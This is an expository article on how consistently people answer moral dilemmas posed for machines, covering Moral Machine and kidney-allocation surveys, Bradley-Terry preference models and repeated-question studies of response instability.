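# Inconsistency, indecision and instability in people's choices on machine moral dilemmas

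## How are people asked what machines should do, and when does an answer show a preference?

Some decisions that machines make or guide determine who gets hurt and who gets help. A self-driving car whose brakes fail may have to hit one group of people or another. A program that matches donated kidneys to patients leaves some patients waiting. For about a decade, researchers have put cases like these to the public in surveys and online games, and have turned the answers into numerical weights that a machine could use. They infer that a person who clicks on one option prefers it. That inference is not always safe, because people sometimes answer the same question differently when they see it again, and some would rather not choose at all.

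### The two standard tasks

Researchers usually use pairwise comparisons, questions that show two options and ask the respondent to pick one. The largest collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website built by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues that opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), they describe a self-driving car whose brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. The website asks "What should the self-driving car do?" and the user clicks on one of two pictures.

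Every dilemma on the site sets two groups of one to five characters against each other, drawn from 20 types that include children, doctors and pets. The designers varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, legal crossing or jaywalking, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. Users answer in sessions of 13 dilemmas. By 2018 the site had gathered 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. These people chose to visit the site, so they are not a representative sample, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as a definitive account of what society wants.

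The kidney task looks plainer. Two patients need a transplant, only one kidney is available, and the respondent reads two columns of facts and decides who should get it. One of the pairs that Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, put to their respondents was this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 15 |
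| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Hours of work per week after the transplant | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

The researchers designed this pair to be a hard choice, with four features in favour of each patient. Other versions of the task use three, four or five features. Both the Moral Machine and this kidney survey use forced choices, in which the respondent must pick one side. Some researchers dispute this format.

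### Why researchers want the answers

Awad and colleagues gave a practical reason for asking the public. Even if ethicists agreed on how a car should handle a dilemma, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the solution and refused to use the cars. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) started from ethicists' disagreement and proposed using aggregated public opinion in place of agreed principles.

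The need is more concrete in kidney exchanges, where patients who have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with one another and a program picks the set of trades. Most exchanges attach a weight to each possible transplant. According to Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, a committee often sets these weights by an opaque and ad hoc procedure. The team tried to get the weights from the public instead. They first asked 100 people which facts about a patient ought to count, and kept the three most popular kinds: age, health behaviour and general health. From these they built eight patient profiles, aged 30 or 70, with one drink a month or five a day, and with either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people then chose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.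 They picked the young, healthy, light-drinking patient in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that profile, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with skin cancer in remission in 6.4% of the comparisons that included that one.

Freedman and colleagues used the resulting weights only to break ties between solutions that gave kidneys to the same number of people, and only in simulation. Even so, their program matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one.

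### From choices to weights

The simplest method is to compare frequencies. Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often users spared characters with one attribute than characters with its opposite, averaging over everything else that varied. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing elderly ones.

To predict choices between pairs that nobody has seen, researchers need a model, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each option a score and makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference between the two scores:

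P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores, which represent how strongly a person favours each option. Economists call such a score a utility. The term exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's.

In most kidney studies the score is itself a sum of the patient's features, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose one respondent's weights are +0.1 for each year of life gained, +0.5 for each child and −0.3 for each daily drink. (These numbers are invented.) Three patients then score as follows:

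| Patient | Years gained | Children | Drinks per day | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 + 0 − 0.3 = 1.7 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 + 1.0 − 0 = 2.0 |
| C | 15 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.8 |

B leads A by 0.3, so the model predicts that this respondent will choose B over A about 57% of the time. It predicts A over C at 71% and B over C at 77%. The choice between A and B is a close call, meaning that the two scores are nearly equal. The weights also imply exchange rates, such as one child counting as much as five years of life for this respondent. A machine with these weights could rank patients whom the respondent never saw.

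In practice, a computer works backwards from the recorded answers to find the weights or scores that make those answers most probable. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 answers per pair. Respondents choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting scores predict 64, 71 and 59. The predictions are slightly off because two independent score differences have to fit three percentages.

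The size of a score is easy to misread. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people choose a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, this does not mean society values the young patient nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues had a similar worry about their top profile, which scored more than four times as high as the runner-up. When they reran the simulation with nearly equal weights in the same order, the program matched almost the same patients, so the result in their application depended almost entirely on the order of the profiles.

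Noothigattu and colleagues applied a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model to an early set of Moral Machine answers, 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They fitted 23 weights to each person's answers, about 14 per person, then averaged the weights across people. The car would take whichever option scored higher under the averaged weights. In tests with two options, the averaged model agreed with a vote among a sample of the individual models 98.2% of the time. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also uses Moral Machine answers, but treats each country as a single voter, with 24 weights that a Bradley-Terry model extracts from its residents' answers.

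### What the method takes for granted

A fitted score summarises clicks. To read it as a person's preference, and to let a machine act on it, a researcher has to assume a good deal about the respondent:

- She ranks every pair, which means that she favours one patient or counts the two as exactly equal.
- Her ranking is transitive: if she favours B over A and A over C, she also favours B over C.
- The wording and layout of the question make no difference to it.
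- It lasts, so that she would give the same answer next week if nothing relevant had changed.

If the assumptions about ranking hold, so that a person's preferences cover every pair of options and are transitive, some utility function reproduces those preferences by giving a higher number to whatever the person prefers (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020, *Indecision Modeling*). The assumptions about wording and time let a researcher measure that function online and use it in a hospital a year later.

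Researchers have stated these assumptions, often in order to question them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, write that the standard approach assumes preferences are stable and often represents them with linear utility functions like the weighted sum above. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, observe that researchers almost always survey each person only once. They imagine a doctor who tells a health authority one day that fairness between hospitals should come before the number of patients treated, and says the opposite the next day. The authority would not know which policy the doctor prefers, or whether the doctor prefers either.

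Transitivity is a special case because the Bradley-Terry model imposes it by giving each option a numerical score, and numbers cannot be ranked in a circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on training language models from human choices, makes this point about the model in general. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when answers do not come from underlying scores, the fit returns the nearest set of probabilities that scores could have produced, which can still be far from the actual answers. For example, suppose a respondent always picks patient A over B, B over C and C over A. If each patient has one free score, the best fit makes all three scores equal and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, although her choice in each pair never varied.

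### Four ways an answer can fail to show a preference

Each of the assumptions can break without the others. Patients A, B and C from the table above are enough to show how.

A respondent picks A over B because A would gain more years of life, B over C because B does not drink, and C over A because C has a child. These answers are inconsistent, since no single ranking produces all of them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that, in general, such cycles occur because different attributes dominate different comparisons. Yet this respondent may give the same three answers every week, however the options are laid out, and without wanting to decline to answer. A survey that tested only whether her answers stay the same over time would therefore miss the inconsistency.

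**Changing the answer on repetition.** Suppose a respondent picks B over A on Monday and A over B on Thursday, from an identical screen, and ranks C last both times. Her answers are unstable, but each day's answers fit a consistent ranking. Her weights may not have changed either. The Bradley-Terry model gives each choice a probability, and if B scores 0.3 higher than A, she would still pick A about four times in ten. One changed answer on a close choice is therefore weak evidence that her preference changed.

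Psychologists have formal tests that separate variation in a person's choices from contradiction. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015), a commentary on an earlier experiment of the same name, applies two of them. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a person picks B over A at least half the time, and A over C at least half the time, she also picks B over C at least half the time. The random preference model supposes that she has a complete ranking at every moment, though the ranking may change from one moment to the next. Under this model, if she picks B over A on 80% of occasions and A over C on 80%, she must pick B over C on at least 60%. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with injuries to part of the frontal lobe, uses this second test.

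**Being moved by order or wording.** An order effect is a change in answers caused by the sequence in which a survey presents things. For example, a respondent might pick A when years of life gained head the list and B when the number of children does. If the layout never varies, she gives the same answer every time and looks stable. Researchers guard against order effects by shuffling the layout. Freedman and colleagues swapped the positions of the two patients for half of their respondents, which balances out any pull toward the top of the screen in the group's totals but doesn't remove it from individual answers. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled positions and features between repetitions of the same question, so an order effect shows up as a changed answer and can add to the measured instability.

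**Not wanting to choose.** A respondent asked to choose between patients A and B wants to flip a coin. She would give the same answer next month and under any wording, and she readily ranks both patients above C. She may consider A and B exactly equal, in which case equal scores describe her preference well. Or her preference may be incomplete, meaning that she ranks neither patient above the other but doesn't consider them equally good either. McElfresh and colleagues let some respondents answer with a coin flip, but a forced-choice survey would make her pick a patient. A researcher who repeats the question will think her preference is unstable if she picks at random, or that she is showing an order effect if she always picks the patient on the left.

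### Disagreement between people and instability within one person

A figure such as "57% choose B" can mean two different things. When Freedman and colleagues pool everybody's answers, it is the chance that a randomly selected respondent picks B. When Boerstler and colleagues fit the same model to one person, it is the chance that this person picks B on a given occasion.

Suppose that ten people each answer the question about A and B ten times, and that 60 of the 100 answers favour B. If six people chose B every time and four chose A every time, people disagree with one another but each is perfectly stable. The total would be the same if each person chose B six times and A four times, but then everyone would have the same overall pattern and no one would be stable. Boerstler and colleagues therefore report two measures: agreement, which is how all participants' answers together divide between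 the patients, and response stability, which is the share of one participant's answers that match their most frequent answer.

People with stable preferences can still disagree deeply. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes two respondents to the self-driving car task who both want fewer deaths, and whose weights on that feature have the same sign, but one would sooner sacrifice pedestrians and the other passengers. They could both answer consistently and never come to agree. Pooling their answers hides this disagreement. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that a program with one set of pooled scores will always favour the higher-scoring profile, however many respondents chose the other. Collecting more answers of the same kind does not always reveal the disagreement either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that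 pairwise answers from a mixed population are not enough to recover the different preferences within it, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary.

A designer can use a voting rule to settle a disagreement between people once each of them has a view to contribute, but when one person has given two answers, somebody must first decide which one counts as the vote. The Moral Machine's data are little help with that because the site draws most of its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so a user almost never sees the same one twice. Researchers who want to know whether people agree with themselves have to run surveys that repeat the question.

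## How often do people change their answer when asked the same question again?

When people are asked repeatedly which of two patients should get a kidney, they almost never change their answer if one patient clearly has the stronger claim. When a case divides opinion, they departed from their usual answer 10 to 14% of the time in two small studies by Boerstler and colleagues, and up to 20% of the time in a larger study by Keswani and colleagues. Both teams asked the same people about the same pairs of patients over several days. No comparable figures seem to exist for dilemmas about self-driving cars.

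### Repeating the kidney question

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for their first study and 82 for their second through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. They asked each participant to compare 60 pairs of patients a day, five days a week for two weeks. In the first study, they described the patients by four features, such as past crimes and drinks per day. In the second, they used five, including obesity and the number of elderly dependents.

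A computer drew most of the pairs at random, but six pairs came back in every session. They appeared once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two, so anyone who finished Study Two answered each of the six 20 times. The team picked three pairs to be clear and three to be contested. In one clear pair, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B only five, and A also had more dependents, a longer wait and a healthier weight. The most evenly contested pair looked like this:

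| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Hours of work per week after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

The averages below show response stability, or how often participants gave their most frequent (dominant) answer to a pair. Response instability is the rest.

| Repeated pair | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
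|---|---|---|
| Study One, three clear pairs | 99.0–99.5% | 98.9–99.5% |
| Study One, contested pair 1 | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Study One, contested pair 2 | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| Study One, contested pair 3 | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Study Two, three clear pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Study Two, contested pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Study Two, contested pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Study Two, contested pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

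Two of the pairs that the team had meant to be contested in Study One turned out not to be, because about 92% of the answers favoured the same patient. That leaves four pairs that really split the participants, with an average instability of 10 to 14%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%, which is wider than its own results.)

Stray clicks probably account for few of the changed answers. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time, even on the contested pairs.

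Only 5 of the 52 people in the Study Two analysis gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. That sounds worse than it is, since a full set came to 120 answers. Someone who departed from her usual answer just once in a hundred times would still have about a 70% chance of doing so somewhere in 120 answers. The contested pairs tell us more about how people differ. On each of them, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four people had a stability below 60%. (The paper's counts for these pairs add up to 55 people, three more than the analysis included.)

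Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with many more people and harder questions. They described each patient by eight features and planned five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about 45 hours apart on average. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, so each person saw each repeated pair six to ten times.

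This team varied how much the features conflicted. In one of the two easiest pairs, patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B, but B was ahead on everything else. In two other pairs, each patient was ahead on two features and they tied on four. In the last two, each patient was ahead on four features. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six pairs. It was lowest on the two easiest pairs and higher on the other four, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance.

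In both surveys, how often people changed their answer depended heavily on the question, so any overall average is hard to interpret. Average stability across the six repeated pairs in Study Two was 93.1%, but half of those pairs were chosen because almost everyone would agree on them. A survey of contested pairs would have produced an average between 80% and 90%. Neither team repeated the randomly drawn pairs, which made up most of each session, so the rate for an ordinary mix of questions is unknown.

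### What a stability of 86% means

When stability is 86%, the chance that someone will give a different answer next time is usually higher than 14%, because stability measures how often a person's answers match their dominant answer, not how often two single answers match each other.

Suppose a respondent chooses patient A with probability 0.86 every time she sees the pair. If a researcher asks her twice, she changes her answer when she picks A and then B, or B and then A. The probability of this is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%.

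If 86% is an average across people who differ, answers change somewhat less often than if everyone had a stability of exactly 86%. At one extreme, 72 people in a hundred could always give the same answer while the other 28 choose at random with even odds. Their average chance of picking their usual answer would still be 86%, but two answers from the same person would differ only 14% of the time. Study Two falls between these two cases. The standard deviation of stability, a measure of how much people differ, was about 14 percentage points on each contested pair. If choice probabilities stayed constant, two answers by the same participant would have differed roughly 17 to 20% of the time. For the least stable pair in the survey by Keswani and colleagues, where average stability was 80%, the same calculation gives up to 32%.

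The bottom of the scale is also misleading. Stability can't fall below 50% when there are two options, so one might expect 50% from a person who tosses a coin each time. But ten tosses produce an exact five-five split only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise one side comes up more often, and that side counts as the dominant answer. The coin-tosser's average score therefore depends on how often the question appears:

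| Times the question appears | Average stability of someone who tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 6 | 66% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 59% |

Random guessing would have produced a stability score of about 59% for someone who finished Study Two, so a score of 86% is two thirds of the way from guessing to perfect stability. People in the larger survey saw each pair six to ten times, so guessing would have produced 62 to 66%, and their average of 80% is less than halfway from there to perfect stability. Researchers should therefore adjust for the number of repetitions when they compare stability scores between surveys. Fewer repetitions raise the score, so asking less often does not explain the larger survey's lower scores on its hardest pairs.

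Response stability also ignores the order of the answers. A participant who picks A eight times and then B twice has a stability of 80%, and may have reconsidered and settled on B. Another participant with the same score may have picked B on the second and seventh occasions for no reason she could name. Someone who changes her mind once, exactly halfway through, scores 50%, which is lower than most people would score if they answered by tossing a coin. Boerstler and colleagues also pool each participant's two answers from the same session with her answers from other days, so their figures do not separate people who change their answer within a session from people who change it between days.

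### Asking three times about killing one to save five

Psychologists had already found similar changes in a different kind of dilemma. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) used six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. In one of them, a bystander can press a switch to divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated whether the person should act on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with "Neither" in the middle.

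The same people answered the dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. The researchers changed the characters' names between the first two rounds to make the stories harder to recognise. Between those rounds, the 288 participants in the analysis switched from one side of the scale to the other in 14% of cases on average, ranging from 8% for the surgeon dilemma to 20% for the gas leak. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points on the seven-point scale. Participants also moved to the "Neither" option in 5% of cases and away from it in 6%, so about a quarter of all verdicts either switched sides or moved to or from "Neither".

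Between the first two rounds, 46% of people reversed none of their six verdicts, a third reversed one, and the remaining fifth reversed two or more. The 241 people who stayed for the third round reversed an average of 12% of their verdicts between the second and third rounds.

Each of these reversals is a difference between two answers, so the matching kidney figure is the 17 to 20% calculated above for the contested pairs in Study Two, not the similar-looking 12 to 14% instability figure. The comparison is still loose, because the two tasks differ in ways that could matter. Participants in the sacrificial study judge a single act, and the alternative is to do nothing and let five people die. In the kidney task both options are acts, since somebody gets the kidney either way, and there is no default. Boerstler and colleagues cite brain research suggesting that people process these two kinds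 of choice differently, and for this reason they doubted that the earlier results would carry over. Undecided participants could also choose "Neither" in the sacrificial study but had to pick a patient in the kidney task, which by itself would tend to produce more reversals in the kidney task.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also ask whether such changes are real or are measurement error, the gap between what a survey records and what is true of the person. People's moral judgments in daily life could be steady from week to week, with online questionnaires failing to capture them, perhaps because participants do not take far-fetched stories seriously. The repeated answers cannot show which is the case, since a careless answer and a real change of mind look the same in the data.

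How much error is acceptable depends on how the answers are used. Psychologists often check a questionnaire by correlating people's scores on two occasions, where 1 means the scores line up perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. By convention, 0.70 or more is adequate. The sacrificial dilemmas averaged 0.66 between the first two rounds, just under the standard, and 0.74 between the last two, which meets it. But some researchers use a single dilemma of this kind to classify people by their moral outlook. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that about one participant in seven would then be put in one class this week and the opposite class next week, which they consider unacceptable.

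Even if changes in people's answers are only measurement error, they are a problem for anyone who wants to build a machine based on those answers. Boerstler and colleagues argue that a survey whose answers change unpredictably is not a reliable way to find out people's underlying preferences, even if those preferences never change. A designer who asked each person once could not tell which answers would have been different on another day.

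### Are these rates unusually high?

The correlations for the sacrificial dilemmas fall well within the range found for other surveys of moral opinion. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected correlations from earlier studies that gave people the same moral questionnaire twice. The lowest was 0.44, for an interview about moral reasoning. One widely used questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with general moral statements, produced correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 in one study and between 0.46 and 0.75 in another.

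Discrete choice experiments are a closer comparison for the kidney task. In these surveys, people choose between options that differ on several features. Economists use them to estimate what people value in products, public services and medical treatments. For *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*, Xie, Wu and Chen (2022) interviewed members of the Chinese public face to face and gave them ten choices between states of health. They repeated the questions two weeks later, and 76.4% of the choices were the same.

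The researchers also report a kappa of 0.528. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting the 76.4% agreement for the 50% expected by chance gives (0.764 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.528, which is a little over halfway from chance to perfect repetition. Xie and colleagues describe individual responses as relatively stable.

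People's answers to the contested kidney pairs look about as unstable as their choices between states of health, where nobody else's life is at stake. Participants in the Chinese study of health states changed 23.6% of their choices between two interviews, while Study Two implies a rate of 17 to 20% for contested kidney pairs. Answers to the clear kidney pairs were far more stable than either. The studies differ in country, method and interval, so the small gap between their rates means little. But the comparison counts against the idea that people change their answers unusually often on moral questions.

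Kessels (2023), a study of public views on who should get vaccines first, reports that earlier choice experiments that were repeated mostly found similar results over gaps ranging from minutes to years. Nearly all of them concerned environmental policy. Some put the same questions to a fresh sample of the same population, which can show that the group's preferences held steady but not whether any individual's did. A group average can stay the same while many members switch, provided that about as many switch in each direction. This evidence supports using surveys to measure the overall balance of public opinion, but it doesn't show that one person's answer reliably predicts what they will say next month.

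### Who stayed, what they had at stake and how long they waited

Many participants dropped out of the kidney studies. Boerstler and colleagues required at least 300 answers, half of the full set, and 19 of the 30 people in Study One and 52 of the 82 in Study Two met that requirement. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks. Of those, 404 had three or more valid sessions and 132 completed all five.

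If the people who quit were also less careful or less interested, the published rates of changed answers are too low for the public as a whole. The attention checks also lower these rates, because they remove some of the most careless answers. In Study Two, for example, both teams' approach would exclude a session in which someone gave the kidney to a patient whom the transplant would harm. A survey that asks everyone only once would keep more careless answers, because it can't lose people between sessions.

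Each average for a contested pair in Study Two is also uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction, because the study had only 52 participants and they differed widely. The order of the three contested pairs could easily change in a new sample. For the one pair in Study One that split its 19 participants, the uncertainty is about seven points.

The participants were members of the public deciding about invented patients with nothing at stake for themselves, and most worked through dozens of pairs at a few seconds each. Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors or kidney patients might show more or less instability. It is reasonable to expect professionals to be steadier, because they know the facts and may follow a rule, but neither team tested any. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong are cautious about assuming that expertise helps, and cite studies in which irrelevant details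 swayed moral philosophers much as they swayed other people.

The gaps between sessions were short. Participants who completed all five sessions of the larger kidney survey took a little over eight days, and the sacrificial study covered about two weeks. Some participants may have recognised a pair and repeated their earlier answer from memory, which would make them look more stable than they were, although both kidney teams shuffled the layout to prevent this. Over months or years, people also have experiences that could change their views, such as a relative's illness, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. A hospital or car maker would want to use the answers for years, but these surveys provide no direct evidence of how stable answers are over that long.

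### The missing test for self-driving cars

The best-known machine dilemmas involve cars, but no published study seems to have shown people the same vehicle dilemma on different days, with nothing else changed, and counted how often they changed their answer. Boerstler and colleagues say that vehicle dilemmas might give very different results from kidney dilemmas.

Two studies come close to asking people the same question twice. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants judged whether a decision by a car or a human driver was permissible, then judged it again after seeing the outcome. Any change could be a response to the outcome, so it does not measure instability. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* asked people to choose between a car's passenger and one, two,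 five or ten pedestrians, and showed each number of pedestrians in four different settings. This repeats the essential choice, but within a single experiment and with the setting changed each time.

The other results allow a rough guess about dilemmas involving cars. Choosing whether to stay on course or swerve is somewhat like the sacrificial dilemmas, where one option is to do nothing. Choosing between two kinds of pedestrian is more like the kidney task. People changed some of their answers in both formats, so it would be surprising if they never did so about cars. They would probably be most consistent when one option is much better on nearly everything they care about, as they were with kidneys. But the Moral Machine shows its dilemmas as pictures and asks people to choose between whole groups of characters, and nobody has measured how either feature affects stability.

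## Why do the answers change?

People in the kidney surveys changed their answers mostly when the two patients scored almost equally under the weights they themselves gave to each feature. Haste and the number of features seem to explain less. Some people may also have changed their way of deciding from one session to the next. The evidence for this is weaker than it first looks, because someone who always decided in the same way but sometimes made mistakes would produce much the same data.

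### Haste

In two studies, unstable answers tended to take longer than stable ones, the opposite of what we would expect if people changed their answers because they were rushing. Boerstler and colleagues found that unstable answers took a mean of 13.7 seconds in one comparison, against 9.1 for stable ones. Keswani and colleagues found a modest tendency in the same direction in their larger survey. They rescaled each participant's response times from 0 for the fastest answer to 1 for the slowest. After they adjusted for the difficulty of the pair and the number of features the participant used, response stability was about eight percentage points lower at the slow end than at the fast end.

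Thinking longer does not necessarily make people's choices less stable, because people take longest when they value two options about equally, as Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) explain in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*. In one of their experiments, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish way of dividing money and a more generous one. Most of the offers made generosity expensive, and participants chose selfishly 64% of the time. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the difference disappeared when the team compared choices with equal gaps in utility, so it was not evidence that selfishness is instinctive and generosity takes thought. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* cites the same link between near-equal options and slow answers in many kinds of choice, and the experiment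 in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* found it even when people had to hurry. A slow answer in a kidney survey therefore probably means that the respondent found it hard to choose between the two patients.

Researchers have to control how long people have to answer to find out whether haste itself changes the answers, and neither kidney team did. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) controlled it for choices between gambles in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*. In their first experiment, 43 current and former students faced the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds for each choice and once with two seconds. Time pressure made choices less consistent, and slightly more people seemed to follow simple rules, such as comparing only the worst outcomes. It did not systematically change how much risk people wanted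 to take.

Olschewski and Rieskamp needed a mathematical model to tell whether time pressure changes people's taste for risk or makes their choices more random. Suppose people pick the riskier gamble 40% of the time without time pressure and 45% of the time with it. They may like risk more under pressure, or they may be making more random errors, which push any percentage toward 50.

Experiments on sacrificial dilemmas have mostly tested whether haste moves people toward one moral view. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, about 1,100 people favoured the act that saves more lives in 48.6% of cases under time pressure and 45.3% after a delay, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 results from 14,003 participants on time limits and other ways of hampering careful thought,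 and found no significant overall effect. But these are group averages, which can stay the same while individual answers become less stable.

### The number of features

Conflict between the patients' features seems to affect stability more than their number. A long list of facts might overwhelm people, so that they notice different facts each time, but Boerstler and colleagues found that the number of features on which two patients differed explained little of the instability. Among the repeated pairs in the larger survey, people were most stable on the two easiest, although the patients differed on all eight features. They were less stable on two pairs with only four differences, two favoring each patient.

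The number of features that a person actually uses may be more important. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each participant's answers from each session and calculated how much each feature contributed to its predictions. They then measured how evenly the features shared the work, using a quantity called entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₈ ln p₈)

Here p₁ is the first feature's share of the total importance, p₂ is the second's, and so on. Entropy is 0 if one feature decides everything, 0.69 if two features count equally and 2.08 if all eight do. Response stability fell by about 12 percentage points for each unit of entropy. At that rate, someone who relies equally on four features would be about eight points less stable than someone who relies equally on two.

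A high entropy score can mean that a participant weighs many features carefully, and so may face more conflicts, or that she is clicking at random. Random answers raise entropy because the researchers calculated it from the answers themselves. If a participant tossed a coin for every pair, the model would still produce weights for all eight features. Those weights would reflect only chance, which favours no particular feature, so their entropy would be roughly 1.8.

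### Close calls

In the Bradley-Terry model, even a person with fixed weights gives unstable answers when two patients have similar scores. She picks the higher-scoring patient 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2.

As expected, both teams found that people's answers were more stable when the gap between their fitted scores for the two patients was larger. In Boerstler and colleagues' data, the Spearman correlation between gap and stability, which compares two rankings, was 0.54 on the contested pairs. Keswani and colleagues estimated each person's weights from the pairs that appeared only once, then used them to calculate the gap for the repeated pairs. Each additional unit of gap was associated with about four percentage points more stability, and people with smaller gaps were less stable on all six pairs.

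Psychologists have a standard explanation, called sequential sampling models, for why close decisions are both slow and unstable. In these models, a person gathers evidence for each option bit by bit, with some randomness at each step, and decides when one option is far enough ahead. The person decides quickly if one patient has a much stronger claim, but takes longer if the claims are nearly equal, and chance then has more influence on the choice.

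The fitted gap is an imperfect measure of closeness, though, because it also depends on how reliably a person answers. Suppose two respondents agree that one child counts as much as five years of life, but the second applies this trade-off more reliably. The model then gives her larger weights. If they are five times as large, a gap of 0.3 between two patients becomes 1.5, and the predicted chance of choosing the higher-scoring patient rises from 57% to 82%. Only the first respondent appears to face a close call, even though both value the same things in the same proportions. Someone who answers carelessly will seem to find every pair close, so part of the link between small gaps and instability may arise because carelessness produces both.

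General carelessness cannot account for all of the instability, because it does not explain why the same 404 people were less stable on the pairs that the researchers had built around conflicting features than on the easy pairs.

Interviews suggest that the same pair of patients can be a close call for one person and an easy choice for another. Keswani and colleagues separately asked 20 members of the public to talk through their choices, including two contested pairs from Boerstler and colleagues. People decided quickly when everything they cared about favoured one patient. One participant found a contested pair easy because they ignored work hours and waiting time, and the remaining facts all favoured patient A.

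In the other contested pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant called it "a really difficult one" and decided based on years of life. Another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longer. A third reasoned that 10 years could be enough for a child to grow up, and chose A, but added "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The same person could think of different considerations on different days, and her answer could then change even if her general priorities did not.

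Missing information could have a similar effect. Four of the 20 said they needed to know more about the patients, and that the extra facts might change their decision. A respondent might picture the dependent as a toddler on Monday and a teenager on Thursday. She may then give different answers, each sensible given what she imagined, but the survey would record only that her answer changed.

### Has the way of deciding changed?

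All of this is compatible with a person whose priorities stay the same throughout. Both teams also asked whether people's priorities themselves changed, and for this they used model stability, which compares statistical models of the same person from different days. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the 60 answers that a participant gave in one session.
2. Train another model on her answers from a different session.
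3. Give both models the same set of new pairs.
4. Count how often the two models predict the same choice.

Boerstler and colleagues used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, each of them a series of simple tests such as whether patient A has waited longer. To interpret the result, they needed to know how much two models would agree if nothing had changed. They therefore had an artificial respondent answer by a fixed rule and trained models on its answers in the same way. Study One gave these results:

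| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Different participants | 75.2% |
| The same participant in different sessions | 80.9% |
| The artificial rule in different sessions | 88.3% |

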